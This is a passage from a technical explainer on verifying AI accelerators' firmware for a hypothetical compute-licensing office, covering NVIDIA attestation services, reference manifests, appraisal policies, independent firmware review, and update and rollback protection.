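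The example accelerator's usage limit is in firmware on the chip, so an altered host driver would not remove it, provided the firmware doesn't rely on the driver for its information. If a manufacturer put the limit in the host driver instead, or split it so that, for example, the driver counts the computation and the firmware only stops the chip, the GPU's report would be no use for checking it. A verifier therefore needs to know where a rule runs before deciding which component's report to request.

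### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a verifier that can run on the user's own machine or at NVIDIA. In both cases, software near the GPU collects the evidence. A local verifier makes the comparison on the same machine. With the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), the user sends the evidence to NVIDIA, which makes the comparison and returns a signed result.

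| | Local verifier | NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence | User's machine | NVIDIA |
| Supplies the reference manifests | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Supplies revocation status | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Certifies the GPU's identity | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Who can see why a check failed | The user, from the evidence | The user, from NVIDIA's result |

A local verifier thus performs only the comparison locally. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the manifest and OCSP services as components of this method. Intel's service also offers a local option for NVIDIA GPUs, which Intel says replaces only the call to NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS). This option reduces the dependence on NRAS. With the remote option, Intel issues no result if NRAS is unavailable.

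NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds a driver or VBIOS and hosts them in its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service. The Internet Engineering Task Force's wiki describes a public interface through which anyone can list and download them. A licensing office could keep its own archive to detect whether NVIDIA later published different values under the same name, but it could not use the archive to check whether a certificate had since been revoked.

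For data centres with no internet connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, software that stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* limits access to customers that have an agreement with the company. A site that refreshes this data once a week may accept a certificate for up to a week after NVIDIA revokes it.

NVIDIA's legal terms could affect an outside verifier as much as the technology does. Under the September 2026 version, confidential computing is free for development but requires a paid licence for commercial use. The terms let NVIDIA collect IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify a customer's GPUs. Companies that store responses from NVIDIA's services must publish how often they refresh them and promptly pass on news of revocations. They must not stop their own customers from using NVIDIA's services directly,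 which could help a cloud tenant who doubts the cloud provider's word. A regulator that didn't want NVIDIA to know which GPUs it was checking and when would need to examine these terms.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote service. This makes some sense for an ordinary customer, because NVIDIA maintains the software and malicious code on the customer's machine can't forge NVIDIA's signature on the result. But calling the service "Most Secure" assumes that the user trusts NVIDIA. An outsider who doubts the company gets more from a local verifier, because the outsider can inspect the evidence and repeat the comparison. Local verification still can't detect a false reference value or a certificate that NVIDIA issued for a key outside any GPU.

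The licensing office should run local verification on a computer in its own office, not in the operator's data centre. The operator's software would collect the report and certificates and send them to the office. The office would supply the nonce, keep the root certificate and run the comparison. If the office used NRAS instead, it would need to check NVIDIA's signature on the result and confirm that the result contains the office's nonce. Otherwise, the operator could submit an old result.

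### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, the next one. Its 580TRD1 software release made NVIDIA's single-GPU mode generally available for the Blackwell B200. Intel's sample result is for two Blackwell GPUs, and its fields correspond to the same checks of nonce, certificates, signature, manifests and measurements. In the sample, the GPUs' certificates last until the end of 9999 while those for the manifests expire in late 2027, so a GPU's identity is meant to outlast the approval of any particular release.

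NVIDIA's list of claims still defines the architecture check as successful only for Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but the check also succeeded for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample. An office that based its policy only on these definitions could reject chips that NVIDIA supports.

Sources also disagree about how Blackwell boots. Gu and colleagues inferred from NVIDIA's driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, using a procedure like the FSP's on Hopper. The Linux documentation gives the same FSP-driven sequence for both generations and explicitly excludes SEC2. That page describes the nova-core driver, so the two accounts may describe different boot paths. A verifier that only compares measurements doesn't need to resolve this, but someone reviewing the root of trust would have to know which processor's code to examine.

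The effect on performance may influence whether operators accept these checks. In its troubleshooting guide, NVIDIA tells users who can't retrieve a report to make sure that confidential-computing mode is on. An H100 operator subject to regular checks might therefore have to run its GPUs in that mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared performance on a server with eight B200s by running the same work with and without confidential computing, changing nothing else.

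With well-chosen settings, confidential mode reduced the throughput of running language models by about 1–3%. With standard software and poor settings, it reduced throughput by 30–40%. Training on all eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%, because the GPUs have to encrypt the large amount of data they exchange. These figures measure the ongoing slowdown from encryption. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation. A licensing office needs only the signed report, so a chip designed for licensing could in principle provide attestation without encrypting the operator's data, and avoid most of this slowdown.

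In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) described confidential computing on the GPUs of the next platform, Vera Rubin, as still to come, though NVIDIA now lists Vera Rubin among the architectures for which its fleet-monitoring service offers attestation. It would be a mistake to assume that the H100's internal boot order and key derivation also apply to Rubin, since much appears to have changed between the accounts of Hopper and Blackwell.

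The other components of a modern AI server have their own reports. In a GB200 switch system, which connects Blackwell GPUs, the signing keys may be in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the component (see the list in NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*). The certificates of the external roots follow the DICE standards. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* also states that only NVIDIA can issue attestation certificates for these parts, so an owner cannot install its own as it could on a Caliptra device.

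### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs repeated attestation across data centres through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that it offers free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Most of the service concerns efficiency and reliability, such as power use, overheating and memory errors. Attestation is one of its features, and it works as follows:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small program, on each server.
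2. The agent uses NVIDIA's software kit to obtain signed measurements from the GPUs.
3. It sends them to NRAS, which compares them with the reference manifests.
4. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.
5. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a report.

The checks run daily or on demand. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so operators can see what it collects. NVIDIA says the agent only reads data and doesn't change the host's settings. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The owner of an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, can still get a report from it with NVIDIA's other tools.

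Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that routine checks are practical at scale. A licensing office that renewed allowances every month would request far fewer reports than a service that runs daily. But NVIDIA built Fleet Intelligence for operators who want to find problems in their own GPUs, and several features would have to change before it could constrain an unwilling operator.

Operators choose which servers to enrol, so the office would need a separate inventory to notice any GPUs they left out. It would also need the result directly from NVIDIA, or the evidence behind it, because an operator could edit a downloaded report. Open source code for the agent is of limited help because the operator controls the server and can run a modified agent, so the office has to rely on the GPU's signature and the nonce. A pass or fail also gives less information than the full comparison, which matters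 especially if the office wants to accept only some of the releases that NVIDIA considers good.

### AMD and Google

The H100 procedure doesn't apply directly to other vendors' accelerators. AMD advertises DICE identity and attestation for its MI350 GPUs, and Google lists an integrated root of trust for its Ironwood chip. Cremers and colleagues note that both companies belong to DMTF, but membership doesn't show that their accelerators support SPDM. Researchers have also explored confidential computing on other kinds of AI chip, which Gu and colleagues describe as generally easier to customise than commercial GPUs.

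To build a verifier for each chip, an outsider would need the command that produces a report, the root certificate, a source of revocation status, the reference values, and a description of which firmware and settings the measurements cover. A feature name alone doesn't provide all of this. AMD's phrase doesn't show how much of the MI350's firmware the measurements cover. Google's phrase is even less informative, because a root of trust might only enforce secure boot and never sign a report for anyone outside the company.

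Google also designs its own AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres. When an outsider checks an H100 in another company's data centre, NVIDIA vouches for the chip but does not operate it. For a Google chip in a Google data centre, Google would both vouch for the hardware and be the operator under inspection. Even with complete technical documentation, the outsider would want somebody other than Google to have witnessed the chip's manufacture or to hold part of the signing authority.

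## Deciding which firmware to accept

The hashes in a valid report identify an accelerator's firmware images, but nobody can tell from a hash what an image does. Before the licensing office in the running example can accept an image, somebody has to establish which source code produced it and review that code. The office then has to decide whether to allow firmware that works that way.

### Signed, known good, reviewed, permitted

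People use "approved firmware" for at least four different verdicts:

| Verdict | Who gives it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Manufacturer | The manufacturer's key approved this image |
| Known good | Manufacturer | The measurements match a release that the manufacturer publishes |
| Reviewed | Outside laboratory | Somebody independent examined the code for certain kinds of flaw |
| Permitted | Licensing office | The image may run under this particular rule |

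Suppose the manufacturer also sells the example accelerator in countries outside the licensing scheme. For those customers, it builds a version of layer 1 that never starts the usage limit. In the toy numbers, this version has the measurement 31, while the ordinary one has 23. The manufacturer signs this version, so secure boot accepts it, and includes 31 in its published reference values. A laboratory might find nothing wrong either, because a missing usage limit isn't a security flaw in a product that was never meant to have one.

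An operator inside the scheme could then install this build, and a verifier that relied on the manufacturer's list would pass the chip, even if everyone at the manufacturer were honest. The office would catch it only if its own list included 23 but not 31. The office can take its reference values from the manufacturer, but it has to choose for itself which ones to permit.

### Manifests of reference values

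Manufacturers usually publish reference values in a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a file of expected measurements that the issuer normally signs. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* specifies that a manifest identifies its creator, the organisation that produced the values, and the component they describe. NVIDIA uses a format based on SWID tags, which are standard XML labels for software, and the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still developing.

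In NVIDIA's public listing, as sampled on the IETF's wiki in April 2025, each manifest has an identifier, such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` for a version of the H100's driver package. The wiki's sample requests contain no login details, but NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows the request with a key from an NVIDIA developer account.

The wiki also decodes one manifest, for the ConnectX-7 network card. It contains five numbered values: a short setting (00000001) and four SHA-512 hashes. NVIDIA had not documented the setting for this card, so the wiki interprets it from another product's documentation, BlueField-3's. Nothing in the manifest connects the hashes to source code. For GPUs, NVIDIA lists "signed opaque data" among the things it measures, meaning proprietary structures that an outsider can compare but not interpret.

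The ConnectX-7 values are labelled only "NVIDIA", and the product's name appears only in the identifiers of the surrounding file. An office that copied values from many manifests into one database would have to add each product's name, or it might accept one product's hash as another's.

CoRIM can express much more than this manifest does. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the verifier tracks who made each claim. An issuer can also publish a conditional endorsement, which adds a claim only if the device's measurements match. A laboratory could use one to state that it had reviewed any layer 1 with the measurement 23, and the licensing office could use another to permit the same measurement. The four verdicts would then stay separate, each under its own signature, and a policy could require any combination of them.

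A manifest can change even if the firmware doesn't. CoRIM lets an issuer add missing values, correct mistakes, and mark an earlier set of values as replaced, which verifiers must then disregard. An office that has checked a manifest should therefore store the manifest's hash and check the manifest again if the hash changes.

The format is also changing. Birkholz and colleagues released draft 11 in July 2026, but NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* still follows draft 06. Draft 07 removed two outer markers from the file, and the wiki's instructions include stripping them from NVIDIA's manifest before decoding it.

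### What a policy should match

An appraisal policy is the set of tests that a verifier applies to a report. Intel's attestation service offers several kinds for SGX, a technology that isolates a program in protected memory. A policy can specify the program's exact hash, its signer, an exact or minimum security version, and whether debugging is possible. Each choice leads to different mistakes:

| The policy matches | Likely false alarm | Change it can miss |
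|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A harmless update or hardware repair | Anything outside the measured code and settings |
| Version | A harmless release with a new number | A different build with the same number |
| Operational flags | Debug mode during authorised maintenance | New code that leaves the flags unchanged |
| Signer | The manufacturer starts using a new key | Any other image that the manufacturer signs |

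Memory repairs changed the measurements of some Hopper GPUs, which caused false alarms in exact-hash checks. NVIDIA suggests that owners refer their security teams to its notice to confirm that the repair caused the failure. That may satisfy an owner's own staff, but a dishonest operator could give the office the same explanation, so the office would want a repair record for that particular chip. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* describes a modified kernel driver that went undetected because the GPU's hashes never covered the driver.

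In CoRIM, a flag that the issuer leaves out means "unknown", so a policy must not treat a missing debug flag as "off". The same rule applies to DICE certificates.

A small mistake in a policy can matter as much as the choice of test. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains how customers can write policies in the Rego language. NVIDIA describes its example as checking that every device is a GPU and that all measurements match, but the code tests only whether the measurement result has a value, and Rego counts any text as true. That value can be "success" or "fail", so a GPU with "fail" would also pass. NVIDIA's software may reject such a GPU before applying the policy, but anyone who adapts the example should explicitly compare the value with "success".

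The office would also have to add its own list of permitted releases. In the latest version of NVIDIA's claims, a policy can test the driver and VBIOS versions, secure boot and the debug state, but not the individual hashes. The office would therefore permit firmware by version and rely on NVIDIA's manifests to match each version to the right hashes. For a usage limit, it would do better to compare the hashes of all three layers itself and require debugging to be off. This would cause a false alarm after every update the office hadn't yet processed, but the signed build without the limit could not pass.

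### Connecting a hash to source code

Reviewing source code is of little use if the manufacturer compiles something else. A reproducible build produces exactly the same file for anyone who uses the same source code and tools. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that inserts the time or a folder name. Once the manufacturer has removed these differences, a laboratory can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with the chip's measurement. The comparison has to leave out the signature because the laboratory doesn't have the manufacturer's signing key.

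A match shows that the reviewed source produced the firmware. It doesn't show that the source is safe, and a compiler with a backdoor could put the same malicious code into every build. If the source is secret, only people with access to it can make the comparison, and everyone else has to trust them.

A public log of firmware hashes, like the one suggested for chip certificates, addresses the separate risk that the manufacturer might secretly give one customer a special build. Such logs usually hash entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. Proving that one release is in a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes. Observers need to compare the final hash with one another, or the log's keeper could show different versions to different people.

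The build with measurement 31 could still be in the log, since logging a release doesn't make it permitted. But the office would know the build existed and could ask what it was for.

If the manufacturer won't publish its source code, it can put a copy in escrow with a third party, which lets inspectors see it under agreed conditions, such as during a dispute. Escrow also needs reproducible builds, because otherwise the manufacturer could deposit a clean version of the code and ship another. The third party should compile the deposited code when it arrives, since the right tools may be hard to find years later.

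### Independent review under SAFE

The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), known as SAFE, gives manufacturers a common procedure for outside reviews:

1. The manufacturer chooses an approved reviewer and agrees on the scope.
2. The reviewer examines the design, the ROM and the firmware's source code.
3. The manufacturer fixes the flaws, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
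4. The reviewer signs a short report with the firmware's hash and a severity score for each vulnerability.
5. The manufacturer publishes the short report and keeps the detailed one confidential.

During attestation, a verifier can use the hash in the short report to look up the firmware that a chip reports. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) announced that Intel would demonstrate the use of short reports with attestation and that AMD had prototyped a short report for its MI300X GPUs.

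SAFE requires a review of every production version. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that the reviewer of a new release can concentrate on what changed. The three review scopes cover, in order, source code and architecture, the boundaries between components, and physical attacks. The licensing office should insist on the physical scope for the root of trust because the operator has the chip in its own building. Kondziela and colleagues tried to defeat secure boot on one device by inducing faults in its main chip, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

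A SAFE report does not certify firmware as good or give it a pass or fail result, and the reviewer publishes nothing unless the manufacturer asks. The manufacturer can also keep a serious vulnerability out of the report while it works on a fix, typically for up to 90 days. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer option, in which the reviewer confirms that the product meets a set of requirements called SOLID.

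Bryankel's argument that SAFE and attestation together remove the need to trust a single entity is too generous for the office's purposes. Reviewers must be independent of the companies they audit, and they can refuse to issue a report if the manufacturer withholds too much information. But the manufacturer chooses the reviewer and controls publication, and the standard scope covers security flaws, not compliance with a usage limit. The scope is negotiable, so the office could ask for a review of whether layer 1 always starts layer 2 and whether any command can turn the limit off.

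### What reviewers found in Caliptra

Caliptra went through one of the earliest SAFE reviews. Microsoft commissioned the review from NCC Group, which had also helped design SAFE. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on Caliptra's ROM and firmware. Microsoft wanted to know, among other things, whether an attacker could bypass the firmware check, drop a measurement unnoticed or learn the UDS.

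The team reported 26 findings: none critical, two high, five medium, six low and 13 informational. Both high-risk flaws could have undermined attestation.

One flaw was in the ROM, which checked new firmware using a hashing circuit that other parts of the chip could also use. The lock meant to keep their uses separate was faulty, so a malicious component on the same chip could have made the ROM check a clean image and then run a malicious one. Another flaw was in Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment, where adding one component could change the signing keys of others. A report's signature might then not match the key in its certificate, and a verifier would reject a chip running accepted firmware.

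NCC Group retested the code in the week of 9 October 2023 and found one more weakness, in the protection against glitches, bringing the total to 26 findings. Caliptra's developers fixed 25 of them and left one informational finding unfixed. Kisliakov and colleagues list it as "Risk Accepted" in their table, although they write in their summary that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October.

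Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but it contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks in which some of those protections don't apply. The consultants could not check them all, so the review concentrated on the ones that outside input could reach. They compared adding glitch protection in software to playing whack-a-mole and recommended sensors in the hardware. They also pointed out that Caliptra could not reliably measure the component of the chip that had to load its firmware.

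This is good evidence that outside review is worth paying for. Engineers from several large companies wrote the code in public, and two consultants still found a way to run unsigned firmware. Closed accelerator firmware, which is often much larger, probably has comparable flaws. But the result applies only to the code that NCC Group examined, so a later release, which has a different hash, needs its own review.

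### One approver or several

The simplest arrangement is to let the manufacturer decide which firmware is good. It knows the code best, nobody else has to see the source, and it can release an urgent patch within hours. But a single mistake, stolen key or secret government order at the manufacturer could then lead to the approval of firmware that lacks the usage limit.

Suppose the manufacturer, the licensing office and an independent laboratory review each firmware release. If all three must approve it, bad firmware is accepted only if all three approve it, but any one of them can block a good patch. If two approvals are enough, no single party can block a patch, but any two can approve bad firmware.

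Either the chip or the office's verifier can enforce the rule. The chip could refuse to start firmware without enough signatures, as Caliptra does when it requires both the vendor's and the owner's. Or the chip could accept the manufacturer's signature alone, while the verifier checks for the other approvals before it renews the allowance. Checking at the chip keeps unapproved firmware from running, but a slow reviewer would leave every chip exposed to a known flaw by delaying the patch. If the verifier does the checking, operators can patch immediately and the rule can cover existing chips that can report their firmware, but bad firmware can run until somebody acts on the verifier's result.

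Joint approval also means showing source code to outsiders, who may include a rival government's experts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect companies and their home countries to intensely resist mutual inspection of advanced chip production, because it could expose trade secrets. Firmware source code is probably less sensitive than a manufacturing process, but it can reveal unannounced features, as well as flaws that a rival could exploit.

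SAFE limits this exposure by showing the source to one reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Harack and colleagues describe another option, in which both sides agree on a test program and run it on the code inside a confidential-computing environment that keeps the code hidden. This works only for properties a program can test. It also relies on remote attestation of the machine running the test, so the parties would first need to agree on some firmware to trust.

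The hardest case is an urgent patch. The Caliptra review took about eight weeks from the first day of testing to the last confirmed fix, which is far too long to leave a serious flaw open. The office could provisionally accept a patch that only the manufacturer had approved, and renew the chip's allowance for a week instead of a month. But if a patch to layer 1 had removed the usage limit, the chip would ignore the expiry date. The office couldn't rely on an unchanged hash for layer 2 either, because layer 1 supplies that hash.

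A better option is to review only the difference between the old source and the new. If the patch changes 40 lines, a reviewer may be able to read them in a day, and a reproducible build can confirm that the new image contains no other changes. A usage limit in firmware still needs a reviewer on call for as long as the chips are in use, whereas a limit in silicon would need only one review before production.

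## Updating firmware and shutting out old versions

Suppose the manufacturer of the example accelerator finds a bug in layer 1 that lets an operator stop the usage count. It writes a patch, and the licensing office approves it. The patch changes layer 1's measurement from 23 to 25, so at the next boot the secrets of the three layers change from 47, 8 and 88 to 47, 10 and 11. The secrets also changed, to 47, 9 and 1, when the operator installed unapproved firmware with the measurement 24. A new key therefore doesn't show whether a legitimate patch or malicious firmware caused the change.

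An office that stores each chip's final public key now needs 10,000 new records for 10,000 chips, and it cannot calculate any of them in advance. An office that relies on measurements adds only one reference hash, 25.

Changing the keys also limits the damage from stolen secrets. Suppose a thief used the bug to copy the secrets 8 and 88 from a chip. The thief can't use them to compute the new secret 10, which layer 0 computes from 47. The thief can still sign reports with the old keys, but the certificates for those keys contain the measurement 23, which the office can stop accepting. If 47 had leaked too, the manufacturer would have to replace layer 0 as well.

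### Certifying the new keys

The office still has to connect each new key to a genuine chip. The simplest way is for the unchanged layer 0 to certify layer 1's new key, as it does at every boot, so the manufacturer doesn't have to do anything. In Caliptra, the two device identities stay the same through every update, and the chip issues new certificates for the firmware keys above them.

According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra copies the start and end dates of those firmware certificates from the header of the firmware image. A manufacturer could therefore give each release an expiry date. But the owner can add its own dates, which take precedence. An office that suspects the owner therefore can't rely on the expiry dates.

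If no stable key on the chip can certify a new key, the manufacturer has to issue a new certificate for every chip. It also needs good evidence that each request comes from the updated chip. If it accepted a signature from the old key, anyone who had copied that key could get a new certificate too.

Google's DICE profile has a simpler scheme for chips that don't store a manufacturer's certificate. The manufacturer keeps a hash of each chip's lowest public key, which depends only on the UDS. A verifier that receives an incomplete chain can request the missing certificate from an online certificate authority, which checks the key against the manufacturer's records. Firmware updates don't change this key, so the verifier can store the certificate indefinitely.

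### Keeping stored data readable

Certificates do not help patched firmware read data that the chip encrypted for itself before the patch. Suppose layer 2 saves its running count of computation in a file, encrypted with a key derived from its secret, 88. After the patch, its secret is 11, so it cannot read the file. If it restarted the count from zero, every patch would give the operator a fresh allowance.

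Google's profile avoids this by deriving two secrets for each layer. The attestation secret depends on the code, the configuration and everything else the chip measures. The sealing secret, which protects stored data, depends on the signing authority (a hash of the key or keys that secure boot accepts), the operating mode and any hidden inputs, but not on the code.

In the toy calculation, suppose the manufacturer's signing key has the measurement 5 and the other inputs don't matter. Each layer's sealing secret then comes from the secret of the layer below and the number 5, so the secrets are 37, 84 and 69.

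| Layer 1 | Layer 2's attestation secret | Layer 2's sealing secret |
|---|---|---|
| Original release (23) | 88 | 69 |
| Approved patch (25) | 11 | 69 |
| Signed build without the usage limit (31) | 71 | 69 |

The patched firmware can read the old file, but so can the build that the manufacturer signs for customers outside the licensing scheme. This kind of sealing secret protects data from firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, but not from signed firmware the office hasn't permitted. The protection also depends on secure boot, because nothing else in the calculation distinguishes one image from another. Opening the debug port changes the mode, which changes the secret.

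OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, uses a similar method. Its *Identities and Root Keys* describes a "binding tag" in the firmware's manifest that is used to derive the sealing keys, so those keys stay the same across validated updates.

With a TPM, the new register value is predictable. The measurements 15, 25 and 8 bring the register to 12 instead of 89. While the old firmware is running and can still unlock the secret, the operator's update software can seal a second copy of the secret to the value 12. It can then delete the first copy once the new firmware works.

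### Old firmware with a valid signature

Secure boot alone still accepts an old firmware release after a patch comes out, so an operator can deliberately restore the patched bug by reinstalling that release (a rollback). If the sealing secret stays the same across updates, the old release can also read whatever the new one stored.

The usual defence is a security version number, which the manufacturer raises only when a release closes a security hole. The chip stores a minimum number in one-way fuses, and its boot code refuses any image with a lower one. If the old layer 1 has the number 3 and the patch has 4, the old release cannot start once the minimum is 4. NVIDIA's *Ratchet Constraints* gives this rule for its DRIVE vehicle computers. If an image's number is higher than the fuse value, the computer starts the image, and NVIDIA recommends raising the fuse value.

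Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, Caliptra-based chips use fuses to store the minimum SVN they will accept. Each increase permanently burns one more fuse bit, so the minimum can only rise, and the number of bits limits how many times it can do so. Caliptra's own firmware has 128 bits, but the specification's sample configuration gives other components only eight each. When the bits run out, the chip keeps enforcing the last minimum but can no longer raise it to shut out later releases.

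A mistaken increase in the minimum version number is permanent, and the manufacturer can recover only by issuing a release with a number at least as high. Only ROM code burns the fuses that set this minimum, and only when an authenticated image requires it, so that malicious firmware cannot raise it and lock out legitimate releases. Another fuse turns the version check off for development. Caliptra includes that fuse's state in a hash in the chip's first firmware certificate, so a verifier can detect a production chip without rollback protection.

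There are other ways to shut out an old release:

| Method | Can the old firmware still start? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum in the fuses | No | Permanent, with a limited number of increases |
| Revoke the key that signed the firmware | No | Blocks good releases signed with the same key |
| Revoke the chip's certificates | Yes | May need an entry for every chip |
| Remove the old hash from the verifier's list | Yes | Has no effect until the next report |

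Revoking a signing key makes sense if somebody has stolen it, but it is excessive for an ordinary bug. Caliptra can hold four manufacturer keys of its conventional signature type, and a fuse can revoke each one. Before revoking a key, the manufacturer would have to sign its current firmware with the next one, or chips would have no firmware they could boot.

Certificate revocation suits a single chip whose secret has leaked, but it is a poor way to block a firmware release if the chips issue their own certificates. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and Caliptra computes the serial number from the public key, so the list would need an entry for each of the 10,000 chips. The Trusted Computing Group's draft recommends copying the firmware details from a revoked certificate into its entry on the list, so a verifier can at least see which claims are no longer trustworthy.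 NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind a manifest, which affects every chip on that release at once.

The licensing office fully controls only the last method. It can remove measurement 23 from its list at any time and restore it if the patch turns out to be faulty. This also works for chips that have no suitable fuses.

### AMD's versioned key

A key can also depend on security version numbers instead of an exact hash. AMD uses this method for its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which signs attestation reports for protected virtual machines on its server processors. An AI accelerator could use the same method.

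The VCEK depends on secrets unique to the chip and on a set of security version numbers, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). AMD's Milan and Genoa processors have four such numbers, one each for the security processor's bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and the CPU microcode. A release changes the key only if it changes at least one of these numbers.

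Firmware can compute the key for its own version and for every earlier version, but not for any later one. A chain of one-way functions is enough for this. For a component with versions 1 to 4, the boot code starts with the key for version 4, hashes it to get the key for version 3, and continues down the versions in the same way. It gives the running firmware only the key for that firmware's version.

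| Running version | Keys it can compute | Keys out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |

A signature from the version 3 key therefore shows that the chip has firmware version 3 or later, so an operator who rolls back to version 2 cannot produce one. New firmware can use the older keys to decrypt data from before an update and re-encrypt it under its own key. Google's profile describes the same idea for sealing, though it needs extra hardware to enforce the maximum version. Re-encrypting the data doesn't destroy old copies, so somebody who kept one could still read it with the old firmware if the chip accepts a rollback.

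The chip does not certify its own VCEK. A customer sends the chip's identifier and the version numbers to AMD, which generates a certificate on request, valid for seven years. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) also lets customers fetch certificates for versions that AMD has not released yet, so that they can install an urgent patch without waiting. (The same document lists an error for version numbers above the latest, so an operator should test this before relying on it.)

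This service almost certainly requires AMD to keep secret material for every chip. For Milan, a request can contain any of 128 values for each of three components and any of 256 for the microcode, which makes about 537 million combinations per chip. AMD could hardly have collected a public key for every combination in the factory, so it must be able to compute the keys later. Anyone who can do that can also compute the private keys and sign false reports. If a chip certifies its own new keys, the manufacturer doesn't need to keep this secret material.

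AMD publishes a revocation list for each product, but every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, so the list can't identify a single chip or firmware version. To shut out an old version, a verifier has to check that the version numbers in the certificate meet its own minimum.

With versioned keys, the licensing office would still have to compare exact measurements, because the ordinary layer 1 and the signed build without the usage limit could have the same security version number and therefore the same key. The method also depends on the secret at the top of the chain staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper on AMD's Milan processors, reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed used to derive the VCEK.

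### Trying an update before committing to it

AMD separates installing an update from committing to it. In its example, a server starts with version 1.51.1 and the host's control software installs 1.51.21 provisionally. If the new version causes problems, the host can return to 1.51.1. If it works, the host commits to it and can later try newer versions in the same way.

An operator could delay the commit to keep the old version available, but provisional firmware cannot sign with a key for a higher version than the committed one, so a verifier that requires the new key will detect the delay. The host can also install new firmware and keep signing with the old version's key for a while, which gives customers time to fetch the new certificates.

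In Caliptra, by contrast, attestation keys depend on exact firmware hashes, and certificates list security version numbers separately. The first firmware certificate contains the running firmware's version number and the minimum version number stored in the fuses. The office can use that minimum to check whether a chip could still go back to a vulnerable release.

Caliptra has a "key ladder" for secrets that must survive updates. As with the VCEK, firmware can compute the keys for its own version and older ones. The CHIPS Alliance adds a precaution for updates without a full restart: the chip tracks the lowest version that has run since the last cold boot and withholds the keys for anything newer. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the old firmware might remain after the update and get the new keys.

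Caliptra also allows a trial period, but only for some components. A release of one of these can have security version number 10 and a minimum of 7, so the operator can return to versions 7 to 9. For Caliptra's own firmware, the ROM triggers an update of the fuses to the image's number as soon as it has authenticated the image. An operator who tests a patch with a higher number on one chip therefore cannot return that chip to firmware with a lower number.

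### Updating 10,000 chips

The licensing office can't treat every unfamiliar hash as an offence, and it can't accept old firmware forever. For the patch to layer 1, it could proceed as follows:

1. The office adds the measurement 25 to its list and publishes it with the security version number and a deadline. It does this before the manufacturer releases the patch, so the first operators to install it don't cause false alarms.
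2. Operators try the patch on a few chips. The office accepts both 23 and 25, and nobody raises the minimum in the fuses unless the design does so automatically.
3. Operators update the remaining chips. The office requests a new report from each one and, if it keeps records of keys, replaces the old record after checking the certificates and measurements.
4. At the deadline, the office removes 23 from its list and stops renewing allowances for chips that still report it.
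5. Once the patch has proved reliable, the manufacturer issues a release that raises the minimum to 4. The office checks the fuse value in later reports, if the chip includes it.

Burning the fuses comes last so that operators can go back to version 23 if they need to, for example because the patch crashes under heavy load. If they did go back, the office would have to extend the deadline.

Some chips will miss the deadline for good reasons, such as being in storage, away for repair, or in the middle of a training run that the operator doesn't want to interrupt. Operators can often update AMD's firmware while virtual machines are running, but if the installed version is too old, they have to shut down the protected ones first. The office could give a late chip a one-week extension if the operator explains the delay and names a new date. A chip that has been switched off could get just enough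 time to install the patch and send a new report. If a chip misses the second date or sends no report, the office should inspect it.

### How long the overlap should last

Suppose that each week, honest operators update half of the chips still on the old firmware, and that the office renews allowances every four weeks. A chip that gets its allowance just before the deadline can keep running the old firmware for another four weeks.

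| Overlap | Honest chips still on 23 at the deadline | Longest time a dishonest operator can use the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,000 | 5 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 625 | 8 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 39 | 12 weeks |

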